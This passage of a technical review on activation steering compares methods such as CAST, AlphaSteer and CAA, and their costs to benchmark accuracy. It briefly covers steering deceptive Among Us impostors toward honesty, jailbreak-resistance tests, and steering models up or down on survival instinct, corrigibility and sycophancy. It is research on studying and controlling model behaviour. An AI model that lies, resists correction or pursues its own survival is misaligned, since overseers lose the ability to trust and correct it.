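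The problem also affects another of the paper's experiments, in which Llama played the social deduction game Among Us. The impostors have to lie to win, and steering them towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues left out the fixed rule because it might make impostors lose by playing badly rather than by being honest. If they used the target rule at its usual strength, the same objection applies to it, and the mirror rule's 80% is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose.

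### A separate direction for the gate

In the target and mirror rules, one direction decides both whether to steer and which way. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, split these jobs. Their method, CAST, compares the activation with a *condition vector* $c$ that represents a type of prompt, such as a harmful one. If the comparison passes a threshold, the method adds a refusal vector $v$ from then on:

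$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the projection of $h$ onto $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity. Ignoring a nonlinear adjustment that the method applies to the projection, this similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. The gate therefore depends on an activation's direction, not its length, so its boundary is a cone rather than a plane.

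A grid search sets the gate's layer, threshold and direction of inequality to whichever combination best separates the training prompts, which were 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 was *below* 0.048.

The method worked well on unseen prompts from similar sources. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, the rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and from 0% to 2.2%, respectively. But Lee, Padhi and colleagues took the harmless test prompts from Alpaca too, so the results don't show what happens on other kinds of harmless text. They also measured the effect on quality by counting refusals, which doesn't show whether the answers stayed good.

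### Confining the shift to unused directions

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, dispense with the threshold. They compute the steering vector from the activation itself, as a matrix times $h$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta} P h.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ in the null space of benign activations, meaning the directions in which they have almost no component. The matrix $\tilde{\Delta}$ is then fitted by least squares so that harmful prompts receive a shift close to the refusal vector $r$.

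Suppose benign activations lie along the first axis, at points such as $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, and harmful ones lie near $(2, 1)$. Then $P$ discards the first coordinate, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ maps a second coordinate of 1 to $r$. With $\lambda = 1$, the benign points don't move, however large their first coordinate, and $(2, 1)$ moves by $r$. An activation at $(2, 0.1)$ moves by a tenth of $r$, without the target rule's jump. But because the map is linear, an activation at $(2, -1)$ would move by $-r$, away from refusal.

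The guarantee for benign text is only approximate. In a large sample, benign activations vary at least a little in every direction, so there is no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues instead treat the directions with the least benign activity as the null space. Activations from harmless text unlike the sample may still have a sizeable component in those directions. The method therefore depends on its benign examples, much as the target rule depends on where its boundary falls.

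They compared the methods on seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and four tests of ordinary use. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that the model resisted, followed by its accuracy on GSM8K:

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 81 | 100 / 65 | 81 / 0 | 92 / 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 / 96 | 100 / 1 | 67 / 0 | 97 / 95 |
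| Gemma-2-9B | 25 / 79 | 99 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 98 / 79 |

AlphaSteer's average score on the four tests of ordinary use stayed within two points of each unsteered model's. CAST scored zero on GSM8K and on a second, harder set of maths problems in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to its gate misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts, which would be the same failure as on Llama's honesty boundary. But the gate let through most of the safe questions that only sound dangerous, and Llama answered 90% of them, compared with 92% before steering. So the gate may classify harmless text correctly only when it resembles the gate's training data.

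A model that refuses every problem scores zero, so the zeros don't show that CAST destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. With honesty steering, unlike refusal steering, a lower MMLU score more probably reflects wrong answers.

These results also don't isolate the effect of the gate. Llama still had 65% accuracy on GSM8K when Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to *every* prompt. A gate that fired on every maths problem should have done no worse with the same vector, strength and layers, so the CAST runs must have differed in at least one of these. CAST's threshold also needs tuning for each model, and here the developers of a competing method did the tuning. Adding maths problems to CAST's harmless examples might have prevented the drop in accuracy.

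AlphaSteer did worse when another group tested it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a gate that scales the shift separately for each token, and compares it with AlphaSteer over a range of strengths, using MMLU to measure how much each method degrades the model. The gate gave the better trade-off on all three models tested. AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had reported almost none.

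These results can't be used to rank the mirror rule against the other methods either. The AlphaSteer and CAST comparison concerns refusal in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the mirror rule's results concern honesty, compassion and toxicity in much larger models. The methods also take their directions from different data, and CAST decides whether to steer once per prompt, while the mirror rule decides for every token. A fair test would give every method the same steering direction, tune each until it changed the trait by the same amount, and then measure the model's ability on harmless text that wasn't used to calibrate any of them.

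## How capability changes as the shift grows

Selective rules limit the damage by leaving some tokens' activations unchanged, but they can still shift the others too far. Published estimates of how much a longer shift reduces capability vary widely. Some studies found almost no change on MMLU, and one found a loss of 18 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the shift strengths the researchers chose, and several moved activations many times further than needed to cross the decision boundary.

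### What the coefficient does in an idealised model

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the coefficient for a much simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is split into separate concepts, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. Instead of layers, the model has one free vector per context and a linear map from that vector to the logits. The derivation assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

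Because the map to the logits is linear, adding $\alpha v$ changes each token's logit in proportion to $\alpha$. The steered probability of token $z$ after context $c$ is

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}},$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability over the contexts with the target concept minus its average over the contexts without it. Under these assumptions, $M$ is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

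A token's probability rises with $\alpha$ as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps growing, because probability keeps flowing to tokens with a higher $M$, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$. Here is an invented vocabulary of four words, steered towards joy:

| Token | $M$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ |
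|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| happy | 2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| the | 0 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| sad | −1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, but its probability peaks at about 0.34 and then falls as that of "joyful" rises. The probability of "the" also rises a little, to 0.67 at $\alpha=0.3$, before it falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is the general pattern, and that tokens outside the concept peak at a smaller coefficient than tokens inside it. The combined probability of "happy" and "joyful" rises steadily along an S-shaped curve, from 0.05 to nearly 1. At $\alpha=4$ the concept is almost certain to appear, but nearly all of the probability is on "joyful".

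The paper measures overall performance by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For small coefficients, the increase is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that can follow it. The square matters in practice. In the example, a coefficient of 0.1 raises the probability of a joy word by 0.013 and cross-entropy by 0.003. Doubling the coefficient a little more than doubles the first number and quadruples the second. So the first part of a shift buys the most change in the trait for the least damage.

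Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the model already matches its training data perfectly, since such a model can only get worse on those data. A small gain on MMLU doesn't contradict the theorem, because real models don't match their data perfectly and MMLU measures accuracy rather than cross-entropy.

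Accuracy can also stay flat while cross-entropy rises. If the right answer's logit is 2 above the next option's and each unit of $\alpha$ shrinks that gap by 0.5, the model still answers correctly until $\alpha=4$. Benchmark accuracy may therefore stay the same over a range of coefficients, then fall quickly once steering closes the gap on many questions.

All the curves in the theory are smooth. None has a coefficient at which damage begins, and the theory gives no reason to expect damage to begin where an activation crosses a probe's boundary.

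### Why the loss levels off in a transformer

In the idealised model, cross-entropy has no upper limit and grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large. A real transformer behaves differently because each layer normalises the residual stream before using it, which rescales every activation to about the same length. After this rescaling, little of the original activation remains if the steering vector is large.

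The size of this effect depends on the relative step length $r=\lVert\alpha v\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. If the shift is perpendicular to the activation and normalisation only rescales, the original activation shrinks to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its former size:

| Relative step length | Original activation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the shift applies to every token, the logits approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector as the shift grows. In that limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Cross-entropy stops rising because the prompt no longer affects the predictions.

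Experiments to test the theory covered eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around a steering coefficient of zero in every model and levelled off at large coefficients. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a model steered towards mathematics, and "murderous" and "deadly" for one steered towards evil. The theory was less accurate at predicting which tokens would become most likely. Those with the highest $M$ generally dominated only when the steering vector was added to the last layer.

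MMLU accuracy fell as the coefficient grew, but this was plotted for only one concept, evil. The result supports the claim that larger shifts reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how large the reduction would be for other traits.

The S-shaped curve for the concept itself appeared in most cases, though steering early layers gave erratic results. The curve also depended on a lenient test, in which a second language model marked the concept as present if the text contained any related word, even if the text made no sense. For evil, this model initially counted words like "cold" and "sad", which created a false early peak. A stricter prompt removed most of that peak.

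Bas and Novak found instead that, in their 50 behaviours, the trait score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. The two results are probably compatible. Their judge scored each response against a description of the trait, so a stream of loosely related words would score badly, whereas the lenient judge would count it as a success. The curve with the peak is more relevant for anyone who wants usable text.

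### Three reports of large losses

In the same experiments by Bas and Novak, coherence fell steadily as the coefficient increased and approached zero at the strongest settings. It averaged 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting the model to adopt the behaviour. Relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, which apparently include every coefficient from 1 to 20. If so, they depend on the choice of coefficients as much as on the method, and stopping at 5 would have given much higher average coherence with the same vectors.

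In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that designs an intervention from a plain-language description of a behaviour. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values.

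They asked for 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality and empathy, while Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. A judge scored coherence and the behaviour on five-point scales:

| | Unsteered | Prompted | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
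| 70B: MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The paper's headline losses, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are the differences between prompting and Auto Steer. Compared with the unsteered models, Auto Steer loses 17.8 and 12.1 points, which is still a lot for a half-point change in behaviour.

Accuracy varied much more between behaviours than the averages suggest. On the smaller model, it stayed at about 61% for the concise, diplomatic and persuasive behaviours, but fell to 33% for emotional, 32% for humorous and 25% for educational. MMLU questions already elicit formal and analytical answers, so steering towards a similar style changed little. Accuracy fell most for behaviours that were nearly absent before steering and that Auto Steer greatly increased.

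Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect incoherent output rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model failed to put it in the required tag, and they note that missing tags usually came with incoherent responses. A model that has the knowledge to answer but can't finish its reasoning therefore gets no credit, though this is still a failure for the user.

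The experiment by Sprejer and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that the trade-off is fundamental, because they tested each behaviour only at the strength Auto Steer chose. A weaker edit might have kept most of the change in behaviour. Their results also give some reason to doubt the claim, since adding a prompt to Auto Steer on the 8B model produced both a stronger behaviour and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

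The third large loss is in recall of newly learned facts. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, builds on persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Recall rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more often. They then steered against hallucination at every layer. At a coefficient of 2, hallucination returned to its original level, but recall of the new facts fell to 37%, so the model lost about two thirds of what it had learned.

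The drop in recall of newly learned facts probably overstates the general damage. The model may represent a newly learned fact much like an invented one, since neither fits with the rest of its training. A vector that discourages uncertain statements would then suppress both, and the lost recall would be an effect of changing the trait itself. But MMLU accuracy also fell substantially, and most MMLU questions cover material the model learned before fine-tuning, so the shift must have done some broader harm too.

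The researchers also tried preventative steering, which applies the vector only during fine-tuning, so the finished model runs on unshifted activations. This reduced hallucination to the same level, while recall stayed at 79% and MMLU hardly changed.

### Small losses and broken baselines

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, conclude that steering leaves general ability virtually unchanged. They used CAA at one layer of six models, with vectors for three behaviours and coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5, which gives six steered runs per model. The MMLU scores were:

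| Model | Unsteered | Six steered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 |

Gemma's row is not evidence that steering is harmless. Its unsteered score is below the 25% expected from guessing, and its score is identical in all seven runs. Most likely the model kept giving the same letter or the script failed to read its answers, and in either case the score would not reflect a loss of knowledge.

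The 7B Qwen model also has a suspicious baseline. It scores 20 points below the 3B model from the same family, and its largest change is a gain of 12.3 points. Steering towards a short-sighted preference for rewards and steering against it both raised the score by more than 5 points. Neither is likely to have improved the model's knowledge of history or chemistry. A more plausible cause is that the vectors changed how often the model answered in a format the script could read.

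Li and colleagues also tested recall with TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Llama lost up to 3.7 points and Gemma up to 1.1. Each of the four Qwen models had the same score in every run, to the first decimal place. Even a harmless shift would normally change a few answers, so the vectors may not have been active in those runs.

Three of the four models with usable MMLU results lost at most about 3 points. The fourth, Llama, lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six runs, and the largest loss was a quarter of its above-chance score. Its score fell whether Li and colleagues added or subtracted the vector, which fits the U-shaped curve.

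Personality steering gave similarly small losses. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a unit-length difference-of-means direction for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used the highest strength that kept a judge's average fluency rating at 3.5 out of 5 or above. On Llama-3-8B, steering a trait up rather than down then raised its rating by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale, a large effect.

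They tested both directions for all five traits, so each model has ten steered runs. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU, average | MMLU, worst | ARC-Challenge, average | ARC-Challenge, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −6 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.0 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.0 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −6 |

ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions. The paper gives the number of questions as 500, which would allow scores in steps of 0.2 percentage points, but every score is a whole percentage. If the scores aren't rounded, the real number may have been nearer 100, and a single 9-point fall would then be only modest evidence of a real decline. The scores taken together are stronger evidence, since 23 of the 30 steered ARC scores fell and only three rose.

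These results show that a trait can change strongly with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They cover only part of the curve, because the fluency requirement had already excluded the strengths that do obvious damage. That requirement is similar to the capability budgets that other researchers set on benchmark scores.

### How far past the boundary

Most of the coefficients in these studies can be put on a common scale. An unscaled difference-of-means vector spans the gap between the class means, so if a probe's boundary lies midway between them, a coefficient of 0.5 takes the average activation without the trait to the boundary. Twice the coefficient is therefore the length of the step as a multiple of the distance to the boundary:

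| Study | Direction | Coefficient | Multiple of distance to boundary | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Difference of means | 1.5 | 3 | Up to 8.5 points on MMLU |
| *Follow-up experiments* | Difference of means | 2 | 4 at each layer | New-fact recall from 93% to 37% |
| Bas and Novak | Difference of means | 1 to 20 | 2 to 40 | Coherence 49, against 88 with prompting |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Difference of means | Up to 200 | Up to 400 | Cross-entropy rises, then levels off |
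| Bhandari and colleagues | Difference of means, unit length | 4 or 6 | Unknown | Up to 5.4 points on MMLU |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Learned features | Automatic | Unknown | 17.8 and 12.1 points on MMLU |

The figure of 4 depends on the persona vectors having kept their full length at every layer. Bhandari and colleagues use vectors of length 1, so their coefficient is the step length. They divide it between two layers in a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives steps of 3.2 and 0.8 for Llama. Their paper also mentions a global gain of 8 but doesn't make clear whether it multiplies these numbers, so the true steps could be eight times longer.

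Most of the range that Bas and Novak tested lies far beyond the boundary. At a coefficient of 20, the average activation without the trait lands 19 class gaps beyond the mean of the examples with the trait. Incoherent text at that distance is very little evidence of how much quality the model loses by crossing the boundary. The results from Li and colleagues are much more relevant, and the usable losses there range from almost nothing to 8.5 points.

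This scale is limited because class gaps differ in length. CAA's paired prompts differ only in the answer letter, while persona vectors come from comparing whole responses written under opposite instructions. The gap could be a tenth of the activation's length in one study and half of it in another. The relative step length $r$ would account for this difference, but these difference-of-means studies don't report the typical activation length alongside their results, which would take one extra number per layer.

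### Layers, tokens and the form of the test

The same relative step can do more harm at some layers than at others. An early shift passes through more of the later layers, which can amplify it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the Llama model was shifted at layer 14 of 32, a little under halfway through, and lost the most capability. The three Qwen models with usable baselines were shifted between 63% and 75% of the way through and lost little. Because the models differ in family as well as in the depth of the shift, this is only weak evidence that depth matters.

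Steering every layer is riskier because the shifts add up in the residual stream. An activation near the end of a 28-layer model carries all the earlier shifts, unless the vectors are scaled down or later layers remove them. This may be part of why a coefficient of 2 was so damaging in the persona-vector follow-up. Steering every layer with LiSeCo also raised perplexity in two of three models.

The loss of capability also depends on how many tokens a task requires. Suppose steering gives each generated token a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer. A model that only has to pick a letter is almost unaffected, but one that first writes 200 tokens of reasoning derails about a third of the time. This would help explain why MMLU scores fell much further for Sprejer and colleagues, who required written reasoning, than for groups that used the benchmark in its usual form. In Sprejer and colleagues'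 data, the least coherent responses were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent.

The quality of the direction changes how much damage each useful unit of movement causes. With $n$ examples in each class, the expected squared length of a difference of means is

$$\lVert\mu^+-\mu^-\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^++\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^-}{n},$$

where the second term is sampling noise. Say the true gap is 5 and the two traces add up to 1,000. With 10 examples per class, the vector is about 11 long, and with 100 it is about 6. At a coefficient of 4, both move the activation about 20 units in the true direction. The first takes a total step of 45 to do it and the second a step of 24, so the noisier vector displaces the activation much more for the same intended change.

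Bas and Novak's results match this prediction. When they steered Llama towards a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed. They also note that the difference vector between the positive and negative examples got shorter as the dataset grew, as expected if noise made up part of the vector's length.

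Auto Steer sets several learned features to chosen values at once. If a feature rarely takes such values in ordinary text, later layers receive a combination they have seldom processed, which may be another reason learned features fail. The experiment can't separate this effect from those of the step's length or the demands of written reasoning. Separating them would require testing a mean-difference vector of the same length on the same questions.

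None of these six studies steered along a probe's normal. Herbster and colleagues did, but their shifts went well past the boundary, so the MMLU losses they measured don't show how much ability a model loses by just reaching it. Researchers could measure that by testing the model at the boundary and then at increasingly large steps along the normal.

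## Effects on capabilities and behaviours outside the tuning set

Benchmarks used to choose a shift are poor evidence of its effect on anything else. An experimenter who tries many shifts and keeps the strongest one that leaves a few benchmarks intact can report little harm even if the shift damages other abilities. A better test is to fix the layer and coefficient first, then measure the model on new questions, other abilities and other behaviours. In such audits, the intended effect usually carries over to new questions, but steering often damages abilities not used for tuning, especially when the model has to write long answers.

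### Choosing the strongest shift within a budget

Raj tested CAA on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each model up and down on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

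The questions for each behaviour fall into three groups, one for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. Raj first chose the layer, based only on the effect on the behaviour. He briefly tested every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then fully tested the nine layers around the best one at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

The benchmarks came in only when choosing the coefficient. A coefficient was allowed if

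$$\mathrm{LCB}_{95}(\Delta A_k) \ge -\varepsilon$$

for each of three benchmarks $k$, where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy, $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and $\varepsilon$ is a capability budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. From the allowed coefficients, Raj took the one that changed the behaviour most, or zero if no shift qualified. The largest change available at each budget forms what the paper calls the *behaviour–capability frontier*.

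This frontier may overstate the capability lost for a given change in behaviour, because steering at a neighbouring layer might have changed the behaviour slightly less but reduced capability much less. A search over layers and coefficients together would have found that layer.

Raj also reports the relative step length, $\eta$, which is the length of the shift divided by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. The smallest nonzero coefficient, 0.5, moves the average activation roughly to the decision boundary, and a coefficient of 2 moves it about four times as far. These distances are approximate because Raj rescales the seven vectors at each layer to their average length.

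### How many settings passed on new questions

The average effect on behaviour was almost unchanged on new questions. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. The rank correlation between the settings' effects on the two sets of questions was 0.945.

Capability held up less well. A setting passed the final test if it still had a statistically clear effect on the behaviour and also met its budget on new questions from all three benchmarks:

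| Budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Passed the final test | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. A test with this many questions can't reliably detect a one-point loss, so these failures are weak evidence that even a carefully limited shift usually lowers accuracy by more than a point.

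Suppose a shift does no net harm but changes whether the model is right on 5% of the questions, half of them in each direction. Each question then contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the change in accuracy, with a variance of 0.05. With 1,500 questions, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1500}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Even if the measured accuracy doesn't change at all, the lower end of the interval is −1.1 and the setting fails. It can only pass if luck raises its measured accuracy by more than 0.1 points, which happens about 41% of the time on MMLU and HellaSwag and 33% of the time on ARC-Challenge, which had only 1,172 questions in the final test. If the three results are independent, this harmless setting passes all three tests just 6% of the time.

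If 2% of answers changed instead of 5%, a harmless setting would pass 41% of the time, close to the 37.5% in the experiment. Raj acknowledges that statistical noise may explain part of the low pass rate at this budget, but this calculation suggests it could explain all of it.

The 3-point result is more reliable. If 5% of answers change, a harmless setting passes about 99% of the time, so most failures would reflect real losses. But if 10% change, it passes only 82% of the time. That is close to the 80% of actual settings that met the 3-point budget, so noise could explain most of the failures. Reporting the share of answers that changed would show how much of the failure rate is noise. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would take about 7,700 questions per benchmark if 5% of answers change.

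Noise makes harmless shifts fail more often than it lets harmful ones pass. A shift that truly lowers a benchmark score by more than the budget passes that benchmark at most about 2.5% of the time. A setting that passes therefore probably keeps its losses on these benchmarks within the budget, but one that fails may still be harmless.

### Whether the direction matters

Any large enough shift disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may give different answers to questions about sycophancy or survival. To check that the steering direction itself was responsible, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control direction:

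- random directions of the same length as the CAA vector;
- vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs, then rescaled to the same length;
- random directions scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the CAA vector does.

The third control is the most demanding because it matches the size of the change in the output, which Raj measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities with and without steering.

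All three kinds of control had an average effect near zero on the intended behaviour, compared with 0.124 for CAA. The effect of steering therefore depends on the learned direction, not just on the size of the shift.

Raj also counted how often CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 control directions, which is close to beating all 20. It did so in about 96% of settings against random directions, 84% against KL-matched directions and 72.5% against label-shuffled directions.

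The low figure for shuffled labels doesn't necessarily count against CAA. If every positive–negative pair gave the same difference vector, randomly swapping labels would leave a short vector pointing along the original direction or against it, and rescaling would turn it back into the full CAA vector or its negative. Real pairs vary, but some shuffled vectors probably keep a large component along that direction. Their effects cancel on average, but a few are strong, which makes the 97.5th percentile hard to exceed.

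Raj measured only the target behaviour under the control directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a random shift of the same length would lower MMLU accuracy as much. That comparison would help separate the damage caused by a shift's length from that caused by its direction.

### Losses outside the three benchmarks

After fixing the settings for the 3-point budget, Raj ran two more capability tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points on average, over three times the budget. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%.

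The GSM8K test used only 64 problems. If a quarter of the answers change, the 95% margin of error for one setting is about 12 points, so the test would miss many losses of 10 points. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a statistically clear loss, but the other 42 results don't rule out damage. The average across settings is more informative than any single result, but every setting was tested on the same 64 problems, so an unrepresentative selection would skew all the results.

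Perplexity is a much more precise measure here because it is computed over more than 32,000 tokens per model. The rise in log perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with $\eta$, compared with 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. Researchers could therefore use perplexity as a quick warning that a shift is getting large, but it couldn't replace tests of arithmetic.

The three protected benchmarks only require the model to choose among listed options, so the gap between them and GSM8K may come from small disturbances that build up over many generated tokens. If so, an experimenter who protects only multiple-choice accuracy will tend to choose coefficients that are too large for tasks with written answers.

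Open-ended text shows a similar problem with the behaviours. For three of them, Raj had the models answer 24 prompts each in free text, using the same settings, and a judge model rated the responses from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones had been steered:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

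Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. Perhaps the shift made the models less accurate in general, and this outweighed any specific effect on hallucination. But the increase is only about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

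Some steered responses were still running after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed a prompt from the comparison if any of its three responses did this, which happened for 12 of 288 prompts. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 and were split between the prompts steered against refusal (7 of 24) and those steered towards hallucination (5 of 24). These settings had met the 3-point budget on all three benchmarks when Raj chose them. Because Raj removed these prompts, the judge never saw some of the worst text.

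Steering also affected sycophancy less when the test questions were on a different subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the cases with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the other subject.

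### Predicting side effects from the angle between vectors

If the steering vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering one should change the other. One could then predict side effects from the vectors before running any tests. To see how well this works, Raj steered each behaviour while measuring each of the other six, at seven depths in all four models with $\eta = 0.20$, which produced 1,176 measurements.

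The rank correlation between the cosine between two vectors and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29. It was positive in all four models and very unlikely to be due to chance, but too weak to be useful for prediction. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosines and the side effects, the correlation was 0.04, effectively zero.

The cosine between two steering vectors is symmetric, but their side effects don't have to be. For example, steering refusal can change sycophancy a lot while steering sycophancy hardly changes refusal. The angle between the two vectors is the same in both cases, so no function of the angle alone can predict both effects.

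The comparison also uses the second behaviour's difference of means rather than the normal to its decision boundary. Using the normal might improve the prediction, but it would still leave out how the later layers respond. That response matters, since with the same relative step length at every depth, the average side effect was 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and at most 0.016 at the other six depths.

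### Fifteen measures for 23 methods

Three protected benchmarks and a few further tests still leave out most of what a model does. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a larger evaluation suite, SteerScope, with 15 measures. One is how clearly the target concept appears in the text. Eleven cover side effects:

- language quality and instruction following: fluency, relevance to the instruction, and IFEval, which checks whether the model follows explicit formatting rules;
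- knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, the SuperGLUE language tests and competition mathematics;
- safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The last three measure whether the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

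One comparison covered 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Each method was tested on getting as many as 500 concepts to appear in replies to ordinary instructions. To summarise the side effects, Yang and colleagues express the loss on each of eleven measures as a fraction of that measure's range, then average the fractions.

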